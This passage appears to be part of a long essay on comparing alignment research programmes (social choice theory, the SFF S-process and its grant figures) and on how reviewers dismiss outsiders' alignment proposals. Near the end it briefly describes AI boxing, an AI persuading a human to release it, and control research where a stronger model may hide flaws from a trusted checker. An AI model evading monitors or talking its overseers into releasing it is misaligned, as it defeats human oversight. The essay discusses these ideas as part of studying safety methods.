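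He considered accuracy the closest to decisive of the five criteria. But Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Nobody would have made those improvements if the system hadn't appealed to people for other reasons. A funder who judged alignment programmes only by how well they work today would risk rejecting young ones before anyone could improve them.

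### Three programmes in a circle

Suppose a funder is comparing three programmes. A is developing a mathematical theory of reasoning, B builds automated audits of current models, and C looks for training methods that survive every counterexample. The funder ranks the programmes on each of three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Fit to current systems | B | C | A |
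| Coverage of the worst case | C | A | B |

If the funder compares the programmes in pairs and prefers whichever wins on more criteria, the preferences can form a cycle. A beats B on rigour and the worst case, B beats C on rigour and fit, and C beats A on fit and the worst case. The funder therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A committee might not notice this cycle. If it compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, it will choose C. If it starts with B and C, it will choose A, and if it starts with A and C, it will choose B. The programme that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of comparisons can determine the result.

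The funder could give three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Every programme would then get six points. Suppose C drops to last place on fit, below A, and nothing else changes. A now has seven points and B still has six, so A moves ahead of B, even though their order on each criterion is unchanged.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these troubles aren't peculiar to the two rules. He was thinking about how a society could combine its members' preferences, and he asked for a rule that would always produce a single ranking, with ties allowed but no circles. He wanted it to meet four conditions:

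- It works whatever rankings people hand in.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

With three or more options, no ranking rule meets all four conditions. Comparing pairs by majority can produce a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), and awarding points fails the third condition.

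Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that choosing between theories is formally the same problem, with criteria in place of voters. The theorem's conditions seem just as reasonable there; for instance, a theory that is better on every criterion should rank higher. If the theorem applies, there is no acceptable way to weigh the criteria, whereas Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways but no neutral way to choose among them.

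Okasha went through the ways out, and each has a price.

| Way out | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Compare only two options | No third candidate deserves consideration |
| Let one criterion decide, and use the others only to break ties | That criterion outweighs all the others together, and its measurements contain little noise |
| Rule out some combinations of rankings in advance | Those combinations really can't occur, and excluding them is enough to avoid the theorem |
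| Use scores instead of rankings | Scores on different criteria can be compared |

Choosing only the best option instead of ranking them all doesn't help much, because similar impossibility results hold under fairly mild requirements. Letting one criterion decide would be a bad idea in alignment, because if audit results came first, a tiny and perhaps accidental difference in them would outweigh any difference in rigour.

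### Morreau's reply

The philosopher Michael Morreau rejects the condition that a rule must work for every possible set of rankings, because some criteria are what he calls rigid. If one theory is simpler than another, that couldn't have been otherwise, so a rule doesn't need to handle the reverse ranking. Accuracy isn't rigid, because the data might have favoured either theory.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, conceded this point but noted that Arrow-style results also hold for many restricted sets of rankings. Nobody had shown in general whether such a result holds when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary. The economist John Weymark had found a rule that works if neither criterion ever produces a tie, but under that rule, a single criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair among any three theories. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity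 and Mr. Scope*, himself reports that versions of the theorem with a weaker condition apply in his simplified model of science.

This escape looks less useful for research programmes than for finished theories, because a programme's rigour, unlike that of a published proof, can change as people work on it. ARC's work changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026, and its ranking on any of the three criteria could have changed too.

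### Scores that can be compared

Okasha finds the economist Amartya Sen's way around this problem the most promising. Rankings don't show how much better one option is than another, so suppose the funder scores each programme out of ten. The scores below produce the same rankings that led to a cycle.

| | Rigour | Fit | Worst case | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 | 18 | 126 |
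| B | 6 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 48 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 225 |

Adding the scores puts C first and removes the circle, but it assumes that a point of rigour is worth the same as a point on any other criterion. If the funder had marked rigour out of twenty instead, A would have 27, C 24 and B 21. A comes first if a point of rigour is worth more than 1.25 points on either of the other two criteria, and C comes first if it is worth less. So two people who accept these scores but disagree about the winner can see that they disagree about how much weight to give rigour.

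Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because doubling every rigour score doubles all three products and leaves their order unchanged. It assumes instead that zero means none of the quality, so that a programme with a score of 8 has twice as much of it as one with 4. The funder also has to decide how to weight the criteria. If rigour matters more, the funder can square the rigour score before multiplying, and then A beats C by 1,134 to 1,125.

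Okasha accepts that once scores are comparable, many rules meet Arrow's conditions, which leaves the problem Kuhn described of choosing between them. His best examples of comparable scores come from statistics, where the quantities have natural units. A Bayesian, for example, multiplies how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand by how strongly it predicted the evidence, and both numbers are probabilities. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (a reply that reuses Okasha's title), doubts that scientists can often compare their criteria in this way. Okasha thinks they disagree very little, since he had claimed only that such comparisons are possible in some cases.

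Alignment doesn't look like one of the easier cases. A funder can give a programme a 7 for coverage of the worst case, but nobody knows what would make it a 14, or whether it is worth more than a 7 for rigour. The weights still aren't purely a matter of taste. The chapter *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling such criteria "values", because the word suggests that people are free to choose them. If rigorous programmes had usually turned out more useful than loose ones, that would be a reason to give rigour more weight, but the field is too young to have much of a record.

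### How much ten experts know

The rankings in the circle could also have come from three experts, which is the case Arrow had in mind. Experts' opinions are easier to combine when they are given as numbers, because numbers can be averaged. How much the average improves on a single opinion depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes.

Suppose *k* experts estimate the same quantity, say the chance that a programme will succeed. Their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. (In the formula for panels of reviewers, *r* was the reliability of one review. Here it measures shared error, which is a bad thing.) Adding up the estimates gives *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing the sum by *k* to get the average divides its variance by *k*², so

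variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If ten experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of *r* = 0.3, the variance of their average is 0.37σ², where σ² is the variance of one expert's error. About 2.7 independent experts (1/0.37) would give the same variance. If one expert's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of ten independent experts would be off by about 6, and the average of these ten by about 12.

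Adding more experts of the same kind helps little. A hundred experts with *r* = 0.3 provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and adding more would keep the total at about 3.3. Five experts with *r* = 0.1 provide more, equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for alignment experts, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. The field is small, and many people entered it after reading the same few authors. They also post on the same forums, are used to the same objections, and get some of their money from the same place. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), one donor, Jaan Tallinn, was due to support Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, as well as the training programme MATS and individual researchers such as Wentworth. Even if researchers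 don't flatter a funder who prefers one style of research, those who share the preference are more likely to stay in the field and be available for panels.

Some agreement is harmless, because people who have seen the same good evidence should agree. The formula counts only shared errors, and measuring them requires questions with known answers, like those Cooke used to set his performance weights.

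### The S-process

Tallinn allocates his own money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (the S stands for simulation), which is designed not to average away disagreement. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant gets larger. The evaluators discuss the applicants and adjust their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software then calculates the grants from both sets of curves, and the funder can make final adjustments.

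In an invented example of these curves, Hana thinks the first dollar to a theory group would be worth 9 units of good, and the first dollar to an auditing group 6. She thinks the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $400,000 for either group. If she has $300,000 to direct, she gives the first $133,000 to the theory group, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. She then splits the rest between the two groups, ending with $200,000 for the theory group and $100,000 for the auditors, when another dollar would be worth 4.5 at either.

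Joel, another evaluator, agrees with Hana about the auditors but thinks the theory group is worthless. He won't give it any of his share, but he can't stop Hana from funding it from hers. If the fund had averaged their curves before allocating the money, the theory group's first dollar would have been worth only 4.5, and the auditors would have been funded first.

The fund added an averaged evaluator of this kind in its 2025 round, alongside twelve real ones. Six of the real evaluators were in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track. The published results show how much each track and the averaged evaluator recommended:

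| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $1,311,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |

MIRI and FAR AI, a safety research group, both got large sums, but nearly all of MIRI's money came from one track, while most of FAR AI's came from the average. A single total or score would hide this difference. A zero in the average column needn't mean a low opinion of a group, since other evaluators may already have met most of its need.

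The round's recommended grants totalled $34.33 million, well above the fund's estimate of $10–20 million. The announcement lists grants by organisation rather than subject, but six are clearly for other things, such as biosecurity and longevity. Those six total about $3.2 million, which leaves at most about $31 million for AI safety and related work. Part of this was in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors also give. For 2026, the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives a planned total of $14–28 million for the main round, with results due in September.

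Because the curves describe grants of every size, the fund can also rerun the calculation with a different budget and show other donors where extra money would go, which an ordinary ranking can't do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that METR would have received $220,000 of an extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of an extra $15 million.

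### Objections to the S-process

According to a summary of the *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the S-Process is meant to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them like. The summary also mentions controversial grants that some evaluators wanted to disown in public.

Funding every project that at least one evaluator supports risks funding worthless ones. Suppose each of twelve evaluators has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly excited by a worthless project. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them will support it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. But a strange, excellent project that each evaluator has only a 20 percent chance of appreciating will find at least one supporter 93 percent of the time, and would almost never win a majority. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how common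 such excellent projects are and how much good they do. Limited budgets and discussion among the evaluators should prevent some of the bad grants.

The procedure also gives evaluators a reason to score strategically. If Joel expects Hana to fund the auditors anyway, he can mark them down and save his share for a group that only he likes.

Another concern is whether the evaluators were independent. Two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025, Soares and Malo Bourgon, help to run MIRI. The table shows that very little of MIRI's grant came from their track, which is a good reason to publish the columns. But evaluators also talked to one another, and three of the twelve chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how independent those three were.

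The software doesn't remove the need for weights. The fund had expected each of its two smaller tracks to direct $2–4 million, but the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. Much of the outcome therefore depended on how far the funder trusted each evaluator, which the funder had to judge without a formula.

### Comparisons that need no weights

Some comparisons don't depend on how the criteria are weighted. If one programme is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, it is the better programme, as long as every criterion has some weight. Okasha assumes Kuhn would agree that no rational scientist could choose a theory that scored lower than a rival on all five of Kuhn's criteria.

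The rule can't rank A, B and C against each other, because each beats each of the others on at least one criterion. Suppose a fourth programme, D, scores 8 for rigour, 2 for fit and 4 for the worst case. A scores 9, 2 and 7, so it beats D on two criteria and ties on the other. A funder choosing between them can prefer A without deciding how much weight to give rigour. The rule also works with rankings on each criterion, so nobody has to defend exact scores.

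Ranking one programme above another only when it wins on every criterion settles fewer comparisons as the list of criteria grows. If two programmes never tie and each is equally likely to win on any criterion, independently of the others, one will beat the other on all three criteria a quarter of the time. With five criteria, that falls to one time in sixteen. In practice, programmes that do well on one criterion often do well on others, which makes clear wins more common, but a panel that keeps adding criteria to be thorough will still find fewer of them.

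The list also has to include everything the funder cares about. D might cost a tenth as much as A, or be the only programme still worth having if A's main assumption is wrong. Either would be a reason to fund D that the three scores leave out.

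## How outsiders' proposals are dismissed, and how to check the dismissals

A funder can rank only the programmes it has heard of. Many ideas for solving alignment come from outsiders, people without standing, training or contacts among the researchers who judge them. Most of these ideas are never ranked, because someone reads the first page, recognises a type of idea that has failed before, and stops. That reader has made a trivial-failure verdict, a judgement that a proposal fails for a reason so familiar that nobody needs to look at the details. If the proposal had merit, the verdict is a false rejection.

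Reviewers can wrongly dismiss a proposal without being lazy or hostile, because proposals arrive faster than the few qualified people can read them. Reading one closely takes hours, so reviewers may instead match it to a known failure, which takes a minute or two. Suppose Farida, who designs safety systems for lifts, proposes running an AI on a sealed computer and letting out only code that a simpler program has checked. An experienced reader sees "sealed computer" and thinks of AI boxing, the old idea of confining a dangerous AI so that it can only talk to a human. The reader rejects her proposal on the standard objection to boxing, which is that the AI will talk the human into releasing it. That objection doesn't apply to Farida's design, because nobody talks to the AI. Her design may well fail anyway, because the AI might write code that fools the checker.

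### The case for a quick verdict

Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, an advice page for newcomers, defends quick dismissals. Its writer admits that he can't know what is wrong with an idea he hasn't seen, but says he has a strong prior against any single idea that claims to solve all of alignment. People in the field have each heard roughly a dozen terrible "Total Solutions", and discussing them has rarely led anywhere. They are tired of them and unlikely to engage with a stranger who shows no awareness of the usual obstacles.

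The page advises newcomers to work on one subproblem and to state their idea clearly enough that, if it is wrong, someone could show that today instead of in 20 years. Better still, they could look for a flaw in an existing proposal. Most proposals fail, so a critic who assumes a proposal is flawed is more likely to be right than an inventor who assumes their own will work.

A critic in the comments found the page condescending and doubted its main advice. The critic argued that some serious approaches look like attempts to solve everything at once because they divide the problem differently from the people judging them. As an example, the critic imagined a community that thinks of AI safety as a list of harms, such as robots injuring people or stealing things. A researcher tells this community it needs a better theory of uncertainty about logic and presents a long agenda. Its members reply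 that they have no idea what to make of the agenda and suggest starting with a subproblem, such as stopping robots from injuring people. The joke was aimed at MIRI, whose main agenda included that kind of theory, so MIRI would have looked like a crank to this community by the page's test.

The respondent conceded that the page needed rewriting. One of the critic's examples was "act-based" agents, which try at each step to do what a person would want them to do. The respondent worried that supporters claimed too much for such a simple idea, but thought it deserved a hearing because they had stated it clearly enough to criticise and kept defending it in detail. The respondent was objecting instead to people, some of them prestigious, who claimed to have solved alignment in 15 seconds.

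Other people have tried to save readers' time by collecting the standard refutations. LVSN, a LessWrong user, guessed that Yudkowsky would disapprove of more than 99 percent of proposed solutions, and suggested a numbered and sorted collection of arguments for why alignment is hard. Readers could then paste in the right argument, which would be much easier than explaining to each newcomer why their idea doesn't work.

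*We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* gives another reason for such a list. Many people come up with new ideas, assume that someone must have refuted them already, and never share them. These are also false rejections, made by the proposers themselves rather than by readers. A public list would let people check whether their idea was really on it, but broad entries could lead to more false rejections. The thread's entry on boxing, for example, gives three objections: the AI could persuade the human to release it, the human wouldn't understand the consequences of his own actions, and a confined AI might be too limited to be useful. The first objection doesn't apply to Farida's proposal, but a hurried reader would still find "AI box" on the list and stop checking.

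### What a forum's moderators decide

Much informal alignment research appears on the forum LessWrong, whose moderators read every newcomer's first submission before it goes live. In 2023, a surge of people interested in AI made them reconsider which submissions to accept. In *LW moderation* (2023), the moderator Ruby explained that, with a fixed ability to tell good posts from bad, a moderator can reject fewer good posts only by accepting more bad ones.

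Ruby sketched a scale for rating posts from 0 (spam) to 7 (work by the very top researchers). Moderators had been approving posts from about level 2, which were reasonably well written or earnest, even if they thought the ideas were bad. Ruby expected to raise the bar to somewhere between 2.5 and 4, and higher still if more people came. With ten times as many newcomers, the site might have to reject many good posts to avoid being overwhelmed by bad ones. Whether a proposal is accepted therefore depends partly on how many other people are submitting posts at the time.

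The reasons moderators give for rejecting posts also fall short of refuting them. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* includes a draft explanation that lists failure to build on well-known responses and objections as a common reason. The standard messages in *[New] Rejected Content Section* cover beginner-level AI content, muddled reasoning, and introductions that don't make the point clear. A proposal could have all of these faults and still contain a good idea. Rejection means the moderators decided that the proposal isn't worth the site's attention in its present form, but the author, and anyone who later learns that LessWrong turned it down, may take it to mean that the proposal fails.

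LessWrong takes the unusual step of publishing the posts its moderators reject, generally with a reason, and invites readers to look for mistakes. One commenter who looked through them found an article in Chinese, an account of voices at night, and posts, such as beginners' questions, that he thought would be fine once a month but too much every day. He came away with more respect for the moderators. This is some evidence that most of the rejections were sensible, though he, like the moderators, was skimming.

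Ruby admitted to having made mistakes that other people caught, and guessed that there were others nobody had caught.

### More submissions and worse clues

AI writing tools have since made this work harder. They let someone produce a long, fluent proposal in minutes, and they can convince that person it is a breakthrough.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, is for people who believe they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot's help. It lists warning signs: a chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough over a long conversation, the work combines several fields in new ways, the person hasn't published in the area before, and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence" keep turning up. The post suggests that they first ask a different AI system, with no memory of earlier conversations, for a critical review, without revealing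 whose work it is. They should then publicly register a specific prediction before running an experiment that could refute it, and only after that write the shortest possible version and ask other people to read it.

The warning signs are meant for authors, but a busy reader could use them as a filter. They describe the author and the wording, and plenty of good work would trigger some of them. For example, one of the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers was about coherence. According to a note added to the post, AI involvement isn't in itself a reason to dismiss an idea. A commenter pointed out that the second step is too strict as a test of merit, because much real science involves no new experiment. The commenter would rather ask whether authors know the state of the art and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists.

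Figures from neighbouring fields give some sense of the volume. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) reports that submissions to UIST, a conference on human–computer interaction, rose by 26 percent one year and 56 percent the next, nearly doubling over the two years. Submissions to CHI, the field's largest conference, rose by 58 percent from 2023. CHI's chairs described a "collapse in reviewer recruitment" and introduced a new way to reject papers before full review. AI writing may explain only part of this growth, since more people are also doing research on AI.

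*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites an estimate that AI has modified 22.5 percent of computer science abstracts, up from 2.4 percent before ChatGPT. Hardly anyone used such tools then, so most of the 2.4 percent is presumably the method's error. The paper's example of low-value output is more telling. Papers testing for a link between one factor and one disease in a large American health survey appeared at a steady rate for almost a decade, then increased about 47-fold. Many of them tested the same pairs of factor and disease.

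Readers could once save time by judging a paper by its writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the complexity of manuscripts' prose with how well they did in peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. A reader who still treats sophisticated prose as a good sign will therefore often misjudge AI-assisted papers, which are arriving in greater numbers.

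LessWrong first responded by shifting some of the work back to authors. Its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* asked people who used AI for writing to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post, and a later note barred first-time writers from using any AI text. One moderator has since said that the team gets about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day. The team skims and rejects them in 5 to 15 minutes altogether, or about a minute each, while working out which of them had any merit would take hours.

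In 2026 the site went further with the policy announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, under which software rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI-text detector. The moderators lowered the threshold and applied it to established users as well as new ones. People may still use AI for research and light editing, and may include AI text in labelled blocks. In July 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, which also carries alignment posts, began testing a milder measure that adds automatic labels based on detector scores.

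A detector measures how text was written, which is at best a proxy for whether it is worth reading. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that he often dictates a rough draft, has an AI turn it into prose, and edits the result. As he understood the rules, several of his widely read posts would have needed labels. The moderators replied that those posts all scored zero on the detector and were fine, and offered to check borderline cases if people wrote to them before publishing. That works well for someone like Nanda, but a stranger with the same habits and a less distinctive style is more likely to be rejected automatically and has less reason to expect a friendly answer.

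### Evidence that readers turn down good work

The best evidence on false rejection comes from medicine. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a medical school. They gave 142 researchers 15 proposals each, chosen at random from 150, without telling them who had written them. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier research.

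The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field, where a specialist may see more of the faults. Evaluators were assigned at random, so the low scores for novelty can't be explained by the harshest evaluators choosing the most novel proposals. But the study didn't track which ideas worked, and highly novel research often fails, so some of the low scores may have been deserved.

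For *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals' editors and reviewers showed some skill. Papers rejected without review went on to get fewer citations, on average, than papers rejected after review, and papers with lower reviewer scores got fewer than papers with higher ones. But of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, the journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without review.

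The journals accepted only about 60 of the 808 papers. If they had picked 60 at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. So the result doesn't show that editors were biased against the best work, though it does suggest that skill at sorting ordinary papers may be of little use in spotting exceptional ones. Even that depends on treating citations as a measure of quality, and some authors may have improved their papers after the rejection.

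Alignment readers probably share some of these habits, because they too read quickly, know the subject well, and have little to go on when an idea is unfamiliar. The numbers don't apply to outsiders' alignment proposals, though, because the people in both studies were professional researchers. Four fifths of the manuscripts that Siler and his co-authors followed were good enough for some journal to publish, and nobody thinks that four fifths of outsiders' alignment proposals are good. So a quick reader will wrongly reject fewer good proposals in total, but could still reject just as large a share of them.

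In medicine, a mistaken rejection can also be corrected by another journal. The 14 papers became well known because their authors submitted them elsewhere. An outsider whose alignment proposal gets no answer can post it on a blog, but has few other places to send it where a qualified person would be obliged to read it.

### Alignment's own record

Some quick dismissals in alignment have turned out to be right. The person who wrote the post about bad solutions proposed an AI that treats humans as it would want a more powerful agent to treat it. A commenter told him to try breaking his own proposal, and said people with proposals should think for at least five minutes about why they might not work. He found this a bit rude, but he did it. He soon noticed that the AI would have to know what a more powerful mind would think, and that an AI which knew this would already be as clever as that mind.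 Without that requirement, his proposal was just a general moral rule, and he still had the original problem of getting an AI to follow it. Another commenter had similarly concluded that the proposal didn't explain how the AI would come to have the intended value.

Boxing is a harder case. In 2023 Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research published *AI Control*, which examined how developers could safely use a capable model that might be working against them. They had a weaker, trusted model check code written by a stronger one, and tested whether the stronger model could slip in hidden flaws. This approach recognisably descends from boxing, and control research has since become an established part of the field.

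The old objections were right about the old proposal, which was to contain a superintelligence that talked to people. Control research mostly makes a more modest claim about systems that come before superintelligence, and it lets people measure what two of the objections were about, namely how often the untrusted model gets something past its overseers and how much useful work still gets done under the precautions. A reader who had dismissed everything resembling a box would have dismissed control research too. But its authors were insiders who could get a hearing, so the case shows that a familiar verdict can be too broad, but not that an outsider suffered from it.

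Act-based agents similarly looked suspiciously like a total solution in 2016. A year later, a closely related approach, learning from human approval, looked promising enough that Daniel Dewey halved his estimate for MIRI's agenda.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which alignment researchers dismissed an outsider's proposal as trivially flawed and it later proved valuable. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such a case can come to light only if someone else takes up the idea and remembers where it came from. Even in the ELK contest, where ARC read and answered many entries, one entrant had to write back before anyone noticed that ARC had objected to a different proposal from the one submitted.

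### Nearly always right

An experienced reader may be right that his rejections are almost never wrong and still miss a large share of the good proposals.

Suppose outsiders send in 1,000 proposals, of which 5 have real merit. A quick read passes on 60 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones for close study.

| | Passed on | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has merit | 3 | 2 | 5 |
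| Has none | 50 | 945 | 995 |
| Total | 53 | 947 | 1,000 |

Of the 947 rejected proposals, 945 (99.8 percent) were rejected correctly, but the other two were among the five good ones. The rate is high mostly because good proposals are rare. Someone who rejected all 1,000 without reading them would be right 99.5 percent of the time.

The reader's experience won't correct this impression. If he later hears what became of the proposals he rejected, he will hear about hundreds of hopeless ones before he hears about a good one. The mistakes he sees will all be bad proposals that he forwarded. Of the 53 he forwarded, 50 waste a colleague's time, and the colleague will probably tell him so, so over the years he will learn to be stricter.

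A large increase in bad submissions makes him stricter still. Suppose AI tools raise the total to 10,000, none of the extra proposals have merit, and his colleagues can still study only about 50. He now has to reject all but 0.5 percent of the bad ones. If he is no better than before at telling good from bad, and his impressions of good and bad proposals follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the share of good proposals he passes falls from 60 percent to about 25 percent, so he rejects nearly four of the five. But 99.96 percent of his rejections are correct, a higher share than before, so his judgment seems to him to have improved.

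### What each remedy costs

To compare remedies using the same example, suppose a quick read takes 5 minutes, a close one takes 3 hours, and a close reader always recognises merit. The original process then takes about 240 hours and finds three good proposals, or 80 hours for each. We can then ask how many more hours it would take to recover the other two.

| Remedy | Cost to readers | Main weakness |
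|---|---|---|
| Name the exact step that fails | About 79 hours, at 5 minutes per rejection | A reader can write a stock phrase instead |
| Ask authors for their own best counterexample | Very little, because authors do the work | An AI can write one in seconds |
| Hide authors' names | Very little | Vocabulary and style still give outsiders away |
| Give every rejection a second quick read | About 190 hours per good proposal recovered | Readers with the same habits miss the same proposals |
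| Draw lots among all rejections | About 1,400 hours per good proposal recovered | Nearly all the winners are bad |
| Draw lots among doubtful rejections | About 300 hours, if 100 doubtful ones include one good one | The reader has to be doubtful about the right ones |
| Offer prizes | Prize money, plus the time to read more entries | Prizes attract weak entries too |

Naming the failing step, which means pointing to the sentence in the proposal where the known failure enters, seems the most worthwhile check for the effort. In Farida's case, the reader would look for the place where a human listens to the AI and wouldn't find it. If this check recovered even one of the two lost proposals, it would take about as much effort as finding one in the first place. It also gives the author something to answer and lets a third person check the verdict in a few minutes. A collection of standard refutations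 like the one LVSN suggested would make this quicker, as long as readers had to say which step of the proposal each refutation applied to.

A critic can name the step where a proposal fails only if the proposal has steps. If it is too vague, the critic should say "I can't tell what this would do", and readers should record that separately from "this fails".

Asking authors for a counterexample takes readers almost no effort, and it worked with the person who proposed the Golden Rule idea. Two questions from that discussion would be enough for a form: why might this be difficult to implement, and how might it go wrong even if implemented as specified? The answers also indicate whether the author knows the standard difficulties, though less reliably now that an AI can supply the answers. The form could also backfire if readers penalize honest answers. One documented risk of using AI systems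 as reviewers, according to *Prestige over merit* (2025), is a bias against authors who disclose their limitations.

The second reader needs a different background from the first, because the figure of 190 hours assumes that the two make independent mistakes. Each reader misses 40 percent of the good proposals, so both would miss only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), and together they would pass the other 84 percent. They would also pass nearly twice as many bad proposals as one reader would. If both learned the field from the same few authors, the second may reject the same two good proposals for the same reason.

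The evidence so far is discouraging for using AI systems as cheap second readers. According to *Prestige over merit*, AI quality scores correlate only weakly with human judgements. An analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs found that fully AI-written reviews gave ratings too close together to separate good papers from bad. Systems in which several AI agents took different roles did write better and more specific reviews. An AI might be more useful for a narrower job, such as checking whether the sentence a reader objects to is in the proposal.

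Hiding names removes one source of prejudice, but Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators marked down novel proposals even though they didn't know who had written them.

A lottery over all rejections would mostly select bad proposals, because good ones are so rare. It makes more sense among proposals whose quality readers can't confidently tell apart. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has allocated some exploratory grants by having reviewers decide which applications are good enough and then choosing randomly among those. In alignment, readers could set aside every rejection they were unsure of and study a random few each month.

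Prizes encourage authors to put in effort before anyone reads their work. ARC's contest cost about $1,400 in prizes for each proposal received, plus the time ARC spent reading. Publishing ARC's list of known counterexamples probably helped at least as much, because it let entrants reject their own weak ideas before submitting.

### Measuring what gets missed

To compare these remedies properly, we need to know how many good proposals readers miss. The natural check is to read a random sample of 100 rejections closely. In the example, this would take 300 hours, and the sample would have an 80 percent chance of containing neither of the two good proposals.

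Finding no good proposals in a sample of 100 rejections would be reassuring but wouldn't prove much. As with clean safety tests, finding no errors in 100 tries is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of 3 percent, or about 28 of the 947 rejections. A reader who passed 3 good proposals and rejected 28 would have missed 90 percent of them, yet could get the same result on this check as a reader who missed none. If only two good proposals had been rejected, somebody would have to read about 735 of the 947 rejections closely to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

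Planting proposals known to have merit works much better. An organiser takes 20 of them, rewrites them to look like ordinary submissions, and adds them to the queue. If the reader rejects 8, his estimated miss rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 64 percent. That range is wide, but it rules out a miss rate near zero. The test takes less than two hours of his time. With 50 planted proposals and the same miss rate, the interval would narrow to 26 to 55 percent.

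Planting good proposals among the submissions is more efficient than rechecking random rejections, because every planted proposal shows how reviewers treat good proposals, while nearly every random rejection is a bad one. Researchers already test AI auditors in a similar way by planting misbehaviour in a model, and airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage.

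In the best-known example from research, in the early 1980s, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 papers that psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors' names and their prestigious universities with invented ones, and sent them back to the same journals. Three journals noticed. Eight of the other nine papers were rejected, often for serious flaws in method. The loss of prestige may explain this, as people usually assume, but these journals rejected about 80 percent of what they received, and random selection at that rate would reject at least eight of nine papers about 44 percent of the time. The study shows that published papers often fail a second review, but not how much the missing famous names contributed. To measure that, Peters and Ceci would have needed to send some papers with their prestigious names intact.

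An organiser who uses planted proposals to test reviewers in alignment should send the same idea to some reviewers in an insider's vocabulary and to others in an outsider's. If reviewers pass 80 percent of the proposals in the insider's vocabulary and 40 percent of those in the outsider's, the outsider's wording halves a proposal's chance of passing.

Readers need to agree in advance to a test that plants good proposals among the real submissions, or they will reasonably feel tricked. Once they know about it, they will probably read more carefully, which is welcome but means the measured miss rate will be lower than their earlier one. They will also notice if 20 of the next 100 proposals are good, so it is better to spread the planted ones over a year.

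### Who decides which planted proposals have merit

Peters and Ceci could count a paper as good because the same journal had accepted it, but alignment has no equally simple rule. If the organisers choose proposals they admire, the test measures whether readers share their taste.

The safest material for testing how readers treat outsiders' proposals is work whose correctness anyone can check. For example, an outsider's note pointing out the flaw in Max Harms's corrigibility formula would have been correct whatever anyone thought of Harms's wider plan. Organisers could collect flaws like this before their discoverers publish them, rewrite each one as a stranger's submission, and see who dismisses it. This tests whether readers recognise a correct result, but not whether they recognise an important new direction, which is what people worry most about losing.

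Old ideas that readers once doubted and later accepted come closer to that. But alignment is a young field with few such ideas, and its readers know them. Someone shown an early description of AI control would probably recognise it, even if it were well disguised. Choosing only ideas that succeeded also leaves out good ideas that were never reconsidered, so it may make readers look like better judges than they are.

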